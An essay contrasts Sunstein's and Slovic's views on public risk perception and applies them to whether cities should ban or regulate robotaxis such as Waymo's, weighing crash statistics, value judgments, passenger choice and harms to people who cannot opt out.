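Sunstein argues that people often fear the wrong things. A vivid accident comes easily to mind, and people tend to ignore how unlikely an outcome is when it frightens them enough. He thinks governments should correct such errors before acting on them. Otherwise, a city might ban robotaxis after one terrible crash and send their passengers back to drivers who crash more often.

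Slovic agrees that the public makes factual mistakes, but he denies that experts simply see risk more accurately. Experts tend to judge risk by counting deaths, while other people also consider whether the people exposed to a risk chose it, whether it is shared fairly, and whether it could kill many people at once. Slovic thinks these concerns reflect legitimate values that death counts leave out.

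Sunstein's best reply is that a value can't make a false statement true. Most Americans in YouGov's May poll thought an average human driver safer than a self-driving car. This is a belief about crashes, and the evidence on Waymo's cars is strongly against it. Respecting these people's values would include telling them so, since many of them presumably value not being hurt. Sunstein also accepts that even groundless fear is a real harm, and that a government may have reason to respond to it if information fails to dispel it.

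Slovic's best reply is that counting deaths involves values too. He has used the example of American coal mining, which over a certain period became safer per ton of coal but more dangerous per miner, so someone has to choose which count matters. The same problem arises with self-driving cars. Bonnefon imagines human drivers who kill seven people in a billion miles, and self-driving cars that would kill five over the same distance. If people enjoyed the new cars so much that they drove twice as far, deaths would rise from seven to ten, even though the cars were safer per mile. Koopman prefers to count deaths per person for this reason, though that count ignores the value of the extra journeys.

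Sunstein has the stronger case on the crash rate itself. A regulator shouldn't treat a mistaken belief about Waymo's injury record as a value to weigh against that record. But many people in the same poll also objected to drivers losing their jobs or to confusion over liability, and Slovic is right that counting crashes can't resolve those objections. It would also be wrong to assume that everyone who mentions jobs or fairness has no false beliefs about safety.

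### A reason not to ride and a reason to forbid

A passenger who dislikes robotaxis can order another kind of ride. Banning them would spare her nothing further, and would take them away from a blind man who wants to travel alone or a woman who feels safer without a driver. So even a very good reason for refusing a ride doesn't by itself justify stopping other people from riding.

A ban would also increase the danger to passengers and others. Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week. If average human drivers made those trips instead, at about five miles each, there would be about one more serious-injury crash every two weeks. A regulator should count the harm to everyone in those crashes, even though a passenger might consider only the risk to herself.

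Regulators have better grounds for acting when the cars harm people who can't opt out. Pedestrians can't choose whether to share the road with robotaxis, and someone waiting for an ambulance can't choose whether a robotaxi blocks it. These harms can justify a recall, a ban near schools at certain hours or a requirement to publish mileage. They justify a complete ban only if such measures don't work and the remaining harm outweighs the crashes the cars prevent.

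Allowing robotaxis to operate doesn't oblige anyone to ride in them. The German commission called for a balance between personal freedom of choice and the freedom and safety of others, and at present a city can respect both by allowing robotaxis alongside ordinary taxis. That would become harder if cheap robotaxis put human taxi drivers out of business. Someone too afraid to ride without a driver, who now gives up only a slightly safer ride, might then have to stay at home, and the city would have reason to consider keeping some taxis with drivers.
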